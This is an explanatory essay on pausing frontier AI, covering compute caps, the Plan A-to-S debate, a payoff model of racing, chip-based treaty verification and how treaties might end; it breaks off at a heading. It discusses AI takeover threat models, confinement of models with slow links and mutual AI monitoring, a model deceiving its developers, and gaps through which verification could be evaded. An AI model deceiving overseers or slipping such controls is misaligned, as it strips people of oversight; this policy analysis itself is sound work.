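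Companies could gain more time by devoting less computing power to making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that capping this research at 15% of their compute from January 2027 would delay an explosion of AI capabilities by about a year. Companies could use the rest to serve customers or study safety. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) suggest combining the cap with a waiting period, because the cap slows research immediately and the wait has longer-lasting effects. Larsen and Dean think the extra year probably wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover unless governments used it to set up something more durable.

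### Amodei's case against a pause

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects enormous benefits in medicine and the fight against poverty, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

He is confident because he thinks the danger depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, how well they can see what is happening inside them, and whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong. With the right choices, he thinks, they can make the risks "very small". He also expects a careful company to make its rivals more careful. Many people join Anthropic because of its safety practices, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Those companies often become more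 interested in the same practices, he says. He concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that a leading company also speeds up the whole field.

Mowshowitz complains that Amodei says AI can be built safely but doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out in time if he were wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. The worry about authoritarian states applies mainly to a pause that leaves China out. If Amodei would also reject a global pause, his case has to rest on the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can make it safe.

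The AI Futures Project disagrees with him about how long it will take to make AI safe. Lifland reads the second essay as implying that the United States could probably make the risk very small by slowing down at home. He thinks this would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that making the risk very small would probably require an international deal. His group would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate such a deal.

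Amodei's September claim that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe is easier to defend than his November claim of a very small risk. Cutting the risk from 20% to 5% (again, invented figures) would be a great reduction, but few people would call 5% very small. The risk would become very small only if alignment were fairly easy or researchers had much more time.

Some people close to the companies side with his critics on this. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks only for himself, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security, governance and risk management to slow down more sharply later. He expects the risk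 to remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

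## Should anyone stop alone?

Like Christiano, most people who fear extinction from AI want the world to slow down together. They disagree sharply about what a careful company, researcher or country should do while everyone else keeps going. Some think anyone who believes in the danger must stop building now, whatever their rivals do. Others think stopping alone would leave superintelligence to be built by the people who worry about it least.

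### Plans A, B, C, D and S

The terms used in this argument come from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. The group, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had predicted a year earlier that the race between AI companies would end in extinction or in a permanent concentration of power. *AI 2040* describes what the group thinks the US government should do instead, and compares that with four alternatives. Mowshowitz briefly describes each in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

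| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| A | Makes a deal with China under which both slow down and each can check on the other |
| B | Tries to sabotage Chinese projects to buy itself time |
| C | Races ahead, then spends its lead on safety |
| D | Races to superintelligence |
| S | Seeks a complete shutdown, as in MIRI's draft treaty |

Mowshowitz thinks the country is still mostly on Plan D. The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A. Its members put the chance that misaligned AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 30%, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra* (2026). They also object that if a company wins the race and does align its AI, a handful of people, or even one person, would control the world's only superintelligences for some months. The group suspects that the heads of the leading companies know this and carry on because each considers himself the lesser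 evil. It agrees that people should usually choose the lesser evil, but doesn't want to campaign for a strategy so likely to end in extinction or dictatorship.

### Plan A and the road to 2040

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action. Instead, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and stop training new models, although people go on using the old ones. According to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, most other countries have joined by 2030. Members then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities in steps, until models match the best human experts around 2035. They hold the ceiling there while researchers work on alignment, and lift it in 2040.

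The two countries do not trust each other, so the deal has to survive determined cheating. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how it would. Both governments would control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. Companies would have to publish their AI research, which would let dozens of others catch up with the leaders. The plan also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could disable the other's AI chips. This is partly a response to the overhang problem, since a country that left the deal could not count on keeping a stockpile of chips to race with.

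Alexander gives several reasons for not going even more slowly. Arms control agreements tend to break down. The START treaties lasted decades but expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The AI Futures Project also expects inspectors to miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a secret project using them would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms would keep making dangerous AI cheaper to train. Alexander adds that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen while the world waited for an AI that might have prevented it.

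The plan relies on confining the models of the 2030s, so they would not need to be aligned. They would run in data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from rival companies and countries would monitor everything they did and report anything suspicious to humans. Alexander says this would not contain a superintelligence, which is why the plan keeps AI at the level of top human experts until alignment is solved.

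In the scenario, AI does about 85% of all work by 2035 and the economy doubles every year. The US government pays each citizen a dividend that starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. Mowshowitz finds the economic forecasts too optimistic but not crazy, and thinks the plan could survive much slower growth. Around 2040, humans give AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while politicians keep control of everyday policy. Richard Ngo, who helped criticise drafts of the scenario, wants a slower handover, and Alexander would wait until 2100 if the AIs said they needed that long to be sure.

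Semafor's *View* compares the politics of Plan A to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside personal interest and greed. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the plan, agrees that it probably won't happen, but thinks a partial version would still help. Other critics called the chip rules Orwellian. Alexander replied, in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, that they resemble the American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. But Plan A would eventually let China halt work in American data centres, a power no foreign government has over American pharmacies.

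Soares calls *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but expects people who study alignment with the help of AIs to settle on wrong answers. He hopes that Plan A would at least turn up enough alarming evidence for leaders to switch to Plan S. The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to a complete shutdown, but thinks it would be unstable and hard to win support for. Someone choosing between the two plans therefore has to judge how long a shutdown would last, and whether humans would notice if their AI assistants had led them to wrong answers.

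### Alexander's case against stopping alone

In March 2026 Alexander wrote an imaginary conversation for Astral Codex Ten, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*. In it, a supporter of a treaty keeps explaining that America and China would pause together, but the opponent keeps attacking a pause by America alone. By October Alexander had decided that some of his own allies did want people to stop alone. He called their position "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", or SURA, and criticised it in an essay, *Against SURA*.

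Mowshowitz quotes Alexander's three-part definition, which concerns companies, employees and countries that are "alignment-pilled", meaning convinced that alignment is a serious problem.

- Such companies must stop, even if they expect the race to continue without them.
- Such employees should quit, even if they work on alignment and think their company is morally better than its competitors.
- Such countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect others, such as China, to keep racing.

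Alexander adds that people who hold this position have no plan for what happens if the race goes on anyway.

He still prefers a global pause. He uses "Plan A" for any plan that aims at one, including the AI Futures Project's Plan S, and "Plan C" for everything else. Under Plan C, he places his hopes in the companies that take alignment seriously. Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) breaks the idea into four steps. First, the careful companies race to widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause. They then put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible, and release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

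As Mowshowitz summarises the essay, Alexander thinks a global pause probably won't happen, so Plan C worked in many of the futures where humanity survives. Plan C needs people who care about alignment inside the leading companies. If all those people and companies stop, the race continues without them. Campaigners for SURA would therefore destroy the fallback for the sake of a treaty that will probably never come. Alexander also suspects that SURA makes the treaty less likely.

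This argument depends on how good the fallback is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a treaty is 20% and that humanity has a 95% chance of surviving with one. If Plan C would otherwise work 60% of the time, humanity's overall chance is

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 67%.

Suppose that lone stops cut Plan C's chance of working from 60% to 40%. They would then have to raise the chance of a treaty from 20% to 49% to break even, which is a lot to expect. But if Plan C had only a 10% chance of working and the stops halved that to 5%, they would need to raise the chance of a treaty only from 20% to a little over 24%.

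Alexander thinks a really good version of Plan C would work about 90% of the time. He started from his overall estimate of a 25% chance of doom and roughly halved it, because a well-executed Plan C would be much better than the situation he expects. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, told him it was "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months.

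The lead may be even shorter. Kokotajlo asked an audience of about a hundred people, some 40% of whom worked at leading AI companies, how far ahead the first company to fully automate its AI research would be. The typical answer was about three months, Qubit reports. He then asked how much of that lead the company would give up for safety, and the typical answer was a third. A show of hands is weak evidence, but these people know the companies well. If they are right, Plan C in practice means about a month of extra safety work at the most dangerous moment, which is much too little for anyone who thinks alignment will take years.

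### Is Plan C any better than a race?

Mowshowitz grants what he considers Alexander's strongest point, that a treaty is unlikely and many good outcomes would have to come from Plan C. He agrees that SURA would damage Plan C if everyone who cares about alignment followed it, but nobody expects that. Campaigners can only achieve a few more resignations, or perhaps get one company to stop. He thinks reasonable steps of this size probably help Plan C as well as Plan A, because they spread alarm, and a company whose staff and customers are alarmed has more reason to be careful. He also disputes Alexander's claim that people worried about AI have united behind SURA. In his view, even a mild version is a minority position.

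Mowshowitz also expects less from Plan C than Alexander does. He can imagine it working if a series of stopgaps keeps each model trustworthy enough to help align the next. But the stopgaps may not work, the companies may apply them badly, and even a perfectly aligned AI could lead to disaster if nobody has decided what to do with it. He says any of these could justify putting the chance of doom above 90%.

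Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum who has admired Alexander since his teens, judges Plan C by a principle Alexander himself argued for in the 2010s. Alexander said people should prefer methods that work better for those who are right than for those who are wrong. Logical debate is such a method, but violence is not, because it helps whoever is stronger. Buterin thinks Plan C fails this test because any group that believes in its own goodness can decide to build powerful AI before people it considers bad do. He sees little practical difference between Plan C and the openly nationalist case for beating China.

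*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply at length. In it, he repeats that he wants everyone to pause or, failing that, a pause among the most careful companies. He objects only to the idea that if both fail, the better side should surrender. He thinks American party politics is vicious but supports the Democrats as the lesser evil, and he wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out and let the Republicans win. He also wouldn't ask Ukraine to stop fighting because war is evil, or expect a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

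Ben Pace offers other comparisons. In one, drug cartels plan to overthrow the Mexican government, and some citizens raise their own militia to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. A government that stopped the cartels would arrest the militia too. In another, an AI safety company switches to building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than those of a rival already building one. Pace asks whether its employees should stay.

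The two sets of comparisons make different assumptions about winning. A Democratic victory carries no risk of killing everyone, so the lesser evil is worth supporting, whereas a doomsday device may kill everyone whoever builds it. Alexander's comparisons fit better if a careful company is much less likely to cause a catastrophe than a careless one, and Pace's fit better if the two are almost equally likely to cause one. But the Mexican government in Pace's example can arrest both militias, and nobody can yet do that to every AI company. His example is a better argument for governments to step in than for one company to stop by itself.

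### A race between two companies

A simple game makes the incentives clearer. All its numbers are invented for illustration. Companies A and B each choose whether to pause or race. If both pause, each gets 3. If one races alone it gets 5 and the other gets nothing, and if both race they get 2.5 each. But whenever anyone races, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe that costs both companies 10, whoever caused it. A company that races alone can therefore expect

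5 × (1 − *p*) − 10 × *p* = 5 − 15*p*.

The same method gives A's other expected payoffs, and B's are the mirror image.

| A | B | A's expected payoff | If *p* = 5% | If *p* = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Pauses | 5 − 15*p* | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| Pauses | Races | −10*p* | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Races | Races | 2.5 − 12.5*p* | 1.88 | −0.63 |

If B pauses, A does better by racing only when 5 − 15*p* is more than 3, that is, when *p* is below 2/15, or about 13%. If B races, A does better by racing too, unless catastrophe is certain, because in this game A can't prevent catastrophe by pausing. Leading companies reason similarly. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

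When *p* is below 2/15, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by racing whether or not the other pauses, but when both race, both end up worse off than if they had paused. Only an outside rule or penalty can therefore sustain a pause.

When *p* is above 2/15, each company prefers to pause if it is sure the other will, and the obstacle is doubt about whether the other will. With *p* at 25%, A should pause if it thinks B is more than about 52% likely to pause too. With *p* at 20%, A needs to be about 67% sure. Inspections could provide that confidence without changing what either company wants. Demis Hassabis talks as if Google DeepMind were in this position. In January 2026 an interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every other company and country would pause too. He answered "I think so" and added that the coordination would be hard (Shapira, in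 *Special Report*).

The threshold depends on how bad the catastrophe is. If each company lost 100 in a catastrophe instead of 10, a company whose rival paused would gain from racing only when *p* was below about 2%. But if the rival raced, racing would still be the better choice, however bad the catastrophe, because in this game stopping alone leaves the danger unchanged.

### What a lone stop might change

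If one company stopped, the danger would probably change, because the other might feel less hurried and would have less work to copy. Suppose two racers would cause a catastrophe with a probability of 25%. In the game, A does better by stopping alone only if that cuts the probability to below 6.25%, because its payoff from pausing, −10*p* (where *p* is the new probability), must beat the −0.63 it would get by racing. If the probability with two racers is 50%, stopping alone is better as long as it cuts the risk to below 37.5%. If it is less than 20%, A does better by racing even if stopping would remove the risk entirely. So the more likely people think a catastrophe is, the smaller the reduction in risk they need to justify stopping alone.

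Alexander's main fear is that a lone stop could also make the danger worse, even with fewer companies racing. In the game, the two companies are equally dangerous, but if the careful one stops, the careless one reaches superintelligence first.

The game is also played only once, whereas a real company could stop for a while and see what its rivals do. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) complains that Alexander attacks a weak version of the proposal to stop alone and admits this only late in his essay. Irving prefers a limited pause. A leading company would announce that it had stopped capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if its example didn't persuade others to pause.

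Such a trial can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail. With *p* at 25%, moving from a race to a joint pause is worth about 3.6 to each company in the game. If a company lost 0.5 by running a short trial (another invented figure), the trial would be worthwhile on average if the chance of the rival following was above about 14%.

Many campaigners ask each company to promise that it will pause if all the others do, assuming this is easier to agree to than stopping first. Irving disagrees because, to keep such a promise, a company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had really stopped, and companies seldom act on such evidence. A company that stops first can define the pause to suit its own teams and doesn't have to judge anyone else before it begins. But it will still have to judge whether others have followed before it decides to resume, so stopping first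 only postpones the difficulty.

Lifland proposes something similar for the United States. The AI Futures Project wants an early pause partly to show China that America is serious about negotiating Plan A or Plan S. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, America would switch to Plan B, resuming as slowly as it could without losing while trying to slow China down. Because this lone stop has a fallback, Alexander's complaint that SURA has no plan for a continuing race does not apply to it. But America would lose some of its lead during the talks, and if it then went back to sabotaging China, a later treaty might be harder to get.

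The game also leaves out moral rules. Its payoffs count only outcomes, but many people think it is wrong to help build something that might kill everyone, even if somebody else would build it anyway. Mowshowitz doesn't base his own ethics on such rules, yet thinks racing plainly breaks one. He accepts that the stakes might sometimes justify racing, provided nobody pretends it is innocent. Alexander compares working for an AI company with using its products, since customers also support the race. Mowshowitz rejects the comparison because one customer's subscription makes almost no difference, while a researcher works directly on the dangerous system.

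### Whether safety staff should quit

Unlike a chief executive, most employees can't stop their company and can only decide whether to stay. Yoshua Bengio addressed them in his October 2026 essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US is harsher, saying in Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic." She called the philosopher Joe Carlsmith a sellout when he joined Anthropic.

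Holly Elmore argues that safety-minded people can do harm, even through good safety work, by making the AI race look acceptable. In her view, a company that employs well-known critics of reckless AI looks responsible to politicians and recruits while it goes on building the systems those critics fear. In a later interview, Shapira's *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, she argues that AI developers should go to jail.

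Amodei's hope that rivals will copy Anthropic's safety practices to compete for recruits is an argument against safety-minded people refusing to work at AI companies, because it depends on some of them being willing to join one. Alexander's Plan C also needs people to do the alignment work if the race continues, and it would be bad if nobody who understands the problem were working at the companies in the last months before superintelligence.

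Elmore is most persuasive about staff whose presence reassures the public but who cannot change what the company does. Her argument is weaker when applied to someone who could delay a dangerous release or discover that a model is deceiving its developers. Outsiders can rarely tell which kind of employee someone is, and employees have a motive to overestimate their own influence because their salaries and friendships depend on staying.

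People who leave can also speak more freely, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Mowshowitz thinks it is obvious that resigning from a major company while raising the alarm works. But an employee can give this warning only once, and a researcher who leaves quietly gives up their influence without alerting anyone.

The choice looks different for staff who make models more capable. Their leaving slows the company down, which is the purpose of a pause, and they cannot say that they are there to make the models safe. Plan C, however, requires the careful companies to stay ahead, so Alexander needs some of these people to keep working at full speed. Irving's limited pause would instead move them to alignment and products, keeping their expertise in the company without speeding up the race. Only the company's leaders can order that. Until they do, a capabilities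 researcher who wants to stop has to ask for a transfer or resign.

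## Can a treaty be verified, and when would it end?

Governments, like companies, may race because they can't tell whether a rival has stopped. A country that keeps an AI treaty while another secretly breaks it could lose its lead, and everyone could suffer far greater harm if the secret project got out of control. Every treaty proposal therefore depends on some way of detecting violations. Before accepting limits, governments will also want to know how those limits would end.

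### Why inspectors would start with chips

AI chips are easier to track than algorithms, which anyone can copy, or researchers, who can work at any desk, because chips are expensive physical objects that few factories can make. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report for MIRI, counts fewer than 20 factories that produce the most advanced chips. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) estimates that about three of them make the main processors for AI. Inspectors could record each new chip as it left the factory and follow it to a data centre.

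Chips that companies already own are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000. A state with enough hidden chips could also spread one large training run over many sites, such as twenty with 5,000 H100s each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centres worldwide already have capacities above 10 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track the chips themselves rather than rely on finding suspicious buildings.

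### What each method would catch

Scher and Thiergart assume that the United States and China are checking on each other, that each is willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating, and that governments take AI as seriously as the United States took terrorism after the September 2001 attacks. The table gives their estimates of how long each method would take to design and put in place under those conditions. They have low confidence in most of the figures.

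| Method | What it could catch | Time needed | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register, inspections and cameras | Declared chips that go missing | Under a year | Chips that nobody declared |
| Chips that report their location | Chips that have moved | 2 to 4 years | Chips whose secret key someone has extracted |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Attempts to join groups for a large training run | Under a year | Training methods that need little communication |
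| Re-running samples of declared work | False records of what chips did | 1 to 5 years | Work on undeclared chips |
| Secure processors attached to chips | Forbidden computations | 2 to 5 years | Chips without one, or with a hidden flaw |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and forbidden research | Under a year | Projects whose staff keep quiet |
| National intelligence | Large sites, unusual purchases and power use | Under a year | Small or well-disguised sites |

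Counting chips is easier than checking what they are used for. Inspectors would compare the chips in a data centre with the register, install cameras and watch the gates. But the same H100 chip can be used to answer customers' questions or to help train a forbidden model, so inspectors would also need to know what it was computing.

Slow connections between groups of chips could hinder training while still allowing finished models to run. When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange updates to its weights. Chips that only run a finished model mostly send text, which takes up very little bandwidth. An operator could therefore let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside. This would work with existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't have to read the operator's code. But it might be hard to run models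 that handle images or video this way, and better methods of training over slow connections could make the limits ineffective.

Inspectors could learn much more by re-running part of the work. The operator would keep a full record of each training run, including copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors would repeat a few short stretches of the run in another data centre and check whether the results matched. Both governments would need to be confident that the code would not leak from that data centre, which might require new hardware.

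The method also leaves some room for cheating. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a training run that officially needs 10²⁵ FLOP may use 1.5 × 10²⁵. An operator could falsely claim to have repeated calculations and use the extra 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is five times MIRI's cap on training, for something else.

A secure processor would sit beside the AI chip in a sealed box that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with the box. The processor could block forbidden work, and regulators could update its rules remotely. If the box were secure enough, inspectors wouldn't need to know where the chip was. In 2025, more than a year after an influential set of estimates for such technology, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress towards it.

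Governments in a hurry could make up for missing verification technology by giving inspectors more access. Foreign inspectors could live at a data centre and read the code on its chips, but that code may be among the host country's most valuable secrets. If the two sides could agree on nothing better, inspectors could confirm that the chips were switched off.

Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal things that no instrument measures, such as whether a company is keeping a vaguely worded safety promise. Scher and Thiergart propose interviewing researchers on neutral ground and offering asylum to people who report violations. These methods should work best where people can speak without endangering their families, so a repressive government would find it easier to keep a project secret.

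Spies and satellites can search for undeclared sites. Satellites can spot a data centre being built but probably can't tell whether it is for AI. Unusual demand on the power grid is another clue, though a state could power the site off the grid. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips needs about 130 megawatts, and the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce over 100 megawatts.

A conditional treaty would also need a way to check that the model a company releases is the one it gave the testers. Chips could calculate a digital fingerprint of the model's weights and code during the test, and again when the company put the model to use. Scher and Thiergart think engineers have nearly solved this in principle, but they doubt that existing chips could withstand tampering by a determined state. Matching fingerprints also wouldn't show whether the tests were any good.

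### Cheating with fewer chips

Better algorithms would make a secret project steadily easier to hide. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100s to train today. If algorithms keep cutting the requirement by two-thirds a year, the same model will need about 11,000 chips in two years and 1,200 in four. A project that inspectors could easily find today might soon be small enough to miss. If limits on research slowed the cut to one-third a year (an invented figure), the requirement would take about eleven years, instead of four, to fall to 1,000 chips.

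A compute limit can last only if the research limits work, and those are the hardest to verify. Scher calls this a weak point of his own plan. He fears that the United States and China might each set aside some chips and a few top scientists for a secret project. A small team could also make a breakthrough on modest hardware.

Scher hopes inspectors could keep track of the few people who do frontier research, but that assumes humans are doing it. Once AI does most of it, inspectors would have to find out what every copy of a capable model was working on, which he considers a much harder problem. AI is already speeding up research inside Anthropic, so this problem may arise before any treaty is in place.

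The best solution Scher and Thiergart offer is to keep a model's weights in a few heavily guarded data centres and monitor everything the model does there. Security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing the weights could take many years to build, and guarding data centres would not help with models anyone can download.

The methods could also become very intrusive. MIRI's treaty would leave ordinary computers alone, but if algorithms kept improving, home computers would eventually become powerful enough to matter. Scher and colleagues don't know whether anyone could monitor those and say it would be wrong to try. They therefore argue for restricting research, because supervising thousands of specialists now would avoid supervising everybody later. That is a reasonable trade if the research limits hold, but if they don't, governments would have to choose between monitoring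 people's computers and letting the treaty fail.

Governments will also want to protect military secrets. MIRI's draft gives inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, which may be the only way to get generals to accept a treaty. But a government planning to cheat would probably do so at one of these sites. Scher and Thiergart advise countries not to put AI data centres on military bases.

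Supporters of a treaty reply that verification doesn't have to be perfect. Scher and Thiergart want to make cheating so difficult that a forbidden training run takes more than a hundred times as long, so a three-month run would take more than 25 years. Several weak methods can also combine into a strong one. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of exposing a secret project, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. The methods would not be fully independent, though, since a government that fooled the inspectors would also try to fool the spies.

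Inspectors could probably police large data centres fairly soon, but small sites and research would be much harder. Scher and Thiergart think governments could have basic versions of many verification methods within months, and robust ones in a few years, if they made the work a priority. They don't expect any of the methods to work against a superintelligence, so the treaty would have to succeed before anyone built one.

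### START as a precedent

The United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other, but they let each other's inspectors into some of their most sensitive places. The 1991 START treaty limited each country to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years, and each side shared almost all the data its missiles transmitted during test flights. An earlier treaty on shorter-range missiles let inspectors spend thirteen years at the gates of former missile factories, where they could weigh and sometimes X-ray departing vehicles.

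Inspecting AI would be harder than inspecting missiles under START because a chip, unlike a missile, has no obvious purpose. START could also tolerate some cheating, since ten hidden warheads would have made little difference to countries with 6,000 each, whereas one hidden AI project might be decisive. Scher adds that private companies own most AI, that the same progress makes it both more useful and more dangerous, and that people don't yet agree that it is dangerous.

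He also mentions a difference from nuclear weapons that favours an AI treaty. Nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, but a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill everyone, including its makers. A government that believed this would have little reason to cheat, though one that doubted the danger, or trusted its own scientists to handle it, would still be tempted.

START was meant to last fifteen years, with the option of a five-year extension. Either country could leave on six months' notice if it declared that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Its successor, New START, had a ten-year term, allowed an extension of up to five years and cut the notice period to three months. The two countries used the extension, but inspecting missiles could not ensure that either government would want to continue. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, accusing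 the United States of breaking the treaty, and New START has since expired.

Short notice would be riskier in an AI treaty. A country that withdrew with its data centres intact could exceed MIRI's training cap within hours, which is a good reason for MIRI's rule that a departing country must first give up its large clusters. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would be safer, since a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against that because it would also deprive people of the AI they already use.

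### Finke's comparison of exits

Most treaty proposals cover the limits in much more detail than how to lift them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for guidance in eight sets of agreements on weapons and the environment. None of them specified an achievement that would end the whole agreement. Their terms for ending mostly covered what happens when a country wants to leave before the agreement has achieved its purpose.

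Finke wants countries to relax an AI agreement because the danger has fallen, not because one of them has lost patience. They would probably raise the compute limit in steps rather than abolish it. But they might disagree about which danger needs to fall. One government might worry most about AI that escapes human control, another about engineered pandemics, mass unemployment or the breakdown of military deterrence.

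Finke judges each possible exit condition by four standards. The most important is accuracy, meaning that the condition tracks the real risk even when companies try to meet it only on paper. The others, in order, are how much sovereignty countries keep, verifiability (whether everyone can tell if somebody has met the condition), and whether similar arrangements have worked before. This ranking assumes that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

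| Exit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
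| Conditions set later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

The ratings are Finke's own judgements and are not always consistent. For example, he rates the precedent for having no exit condition as low in the text but medium in the table.

Among the possible conditions for ending a treaty, progress in safety scores highest on accuracy, but somebody still has to define that progress. One company paid testers to try to make its model produce harmful answers, and in a total of 3,000 hours none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the company opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relaxed its limits based on the first result would have done so too soon.

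Incidents are easier to count, but people who wanted to keep the limits could cause some on purpose. A few years without incidents from today's models would also be weak evidence that stronger models are safe.

Finke recommends imposing the limits for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the signatories could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A country could leave earlier on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. He bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date, so that signatories could respond if an outsider suddenly started to catch up.

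The plan gives researchers time to learn what safety requires. But the limits would lapse if the signatories agreed on neither the conditions nor an extension, so a government that wanted to resume could refuse both. Finke himself warns that AI companies could spend the last months of a fixed term preparing for a sudden increase in development. Keeping the limits in force until the signatories agreed to relax them would solve this, but would also let one government hold up everyone else indefinitely.

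### Is Plan A easier to end?

MIRI's draft treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a record of success over several years, experts agree that their methods work, and governments can control misuse and the spread of dangerous models. They would also want a single, internationally monitored project to continue AI development cautiously. World leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

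Some supporters of Plan A say this is a weak exit plan. They fear that a halt lasting decades would collapse before safety research was finished, and report that similar arrangements often broke down in their war games. They also think a halt would slow that research, because researchers would have no stronger models to study. Plan A instead raises the limit in steps and removes it in 2040.

Defenders of a halt reply that MIRI's treaty would create a body that could change the rules. It could approve stronger models once developers made a credible case that they were safe, and its members would know far more by then than anyone drafting a treaty today. If the body raised the limit gradually, MIRI's plan would begin to resemble Plan A.

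The two sides would still disagree about what counts as a credible case. Many supporters of Plan A would accept good evidence of containment, whereas their opponents tend to distrust any AI able to solve the hard parts of alignment. Plan A's date doesn't resolve this disagreement, because the scenario assumes researchers have solved alignment by 2040. If they hadn't, governments would face the same decision as under MIRI's draft. Plan A's advantage is that people would learn something at each step, but each step would also bring them closer to a system they might not be able to control.

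### If the limits never lifted

A temporary ban could become permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. An AI ban that outlasted the danger would needlessly deprive the world of medicines and wealth. If it lasted forever, some people would consider the lost potential an existential catastrophe.

Under MIRI's draft, a halt could continue even if every scientist thought it safe to relax, because either the United States or China could veto any relaxation. Scher and colleagues answer that it makes sense to err on the side of a longer ban, since leaders can shorten a halt they later decide they don't need, but nobody can reverse an extinction. This works only if those leaders are willing to give up their control over AI.

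Past treaties do not clearly show which failure is more likely. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, although that treaty had no end date, and New START lapsed. Both treaties restrained the most powerful countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which mainly restrains everyone else, is still in force. An AI treaty would have to restrain both groups, so the strongest countries might leave it while weaker ones remained bound.

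The permanent members of any such system would also hold a lot of power. Officials would know where every large cluster was, decide who could train a model and keep track of leading researchers. A government could use the same powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal authority, control shared between countries, and transparency as safeguards. They also expect an uncontrolled race to concentrate power even more.

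The danger might be greatest when the ban ended. Because the United States and China could amend MIRI's treaty between themselves, they could one day agree to build superintelligence together and forbid it to everyone else. A global project might prevent that, but Finke warns that such a project could become powerful compared with any single country. Requiring many more governments to approve the end of the ban would make a private deal harder, but it would also give many more of them the power to keep the ban going.

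## How have governments responded?

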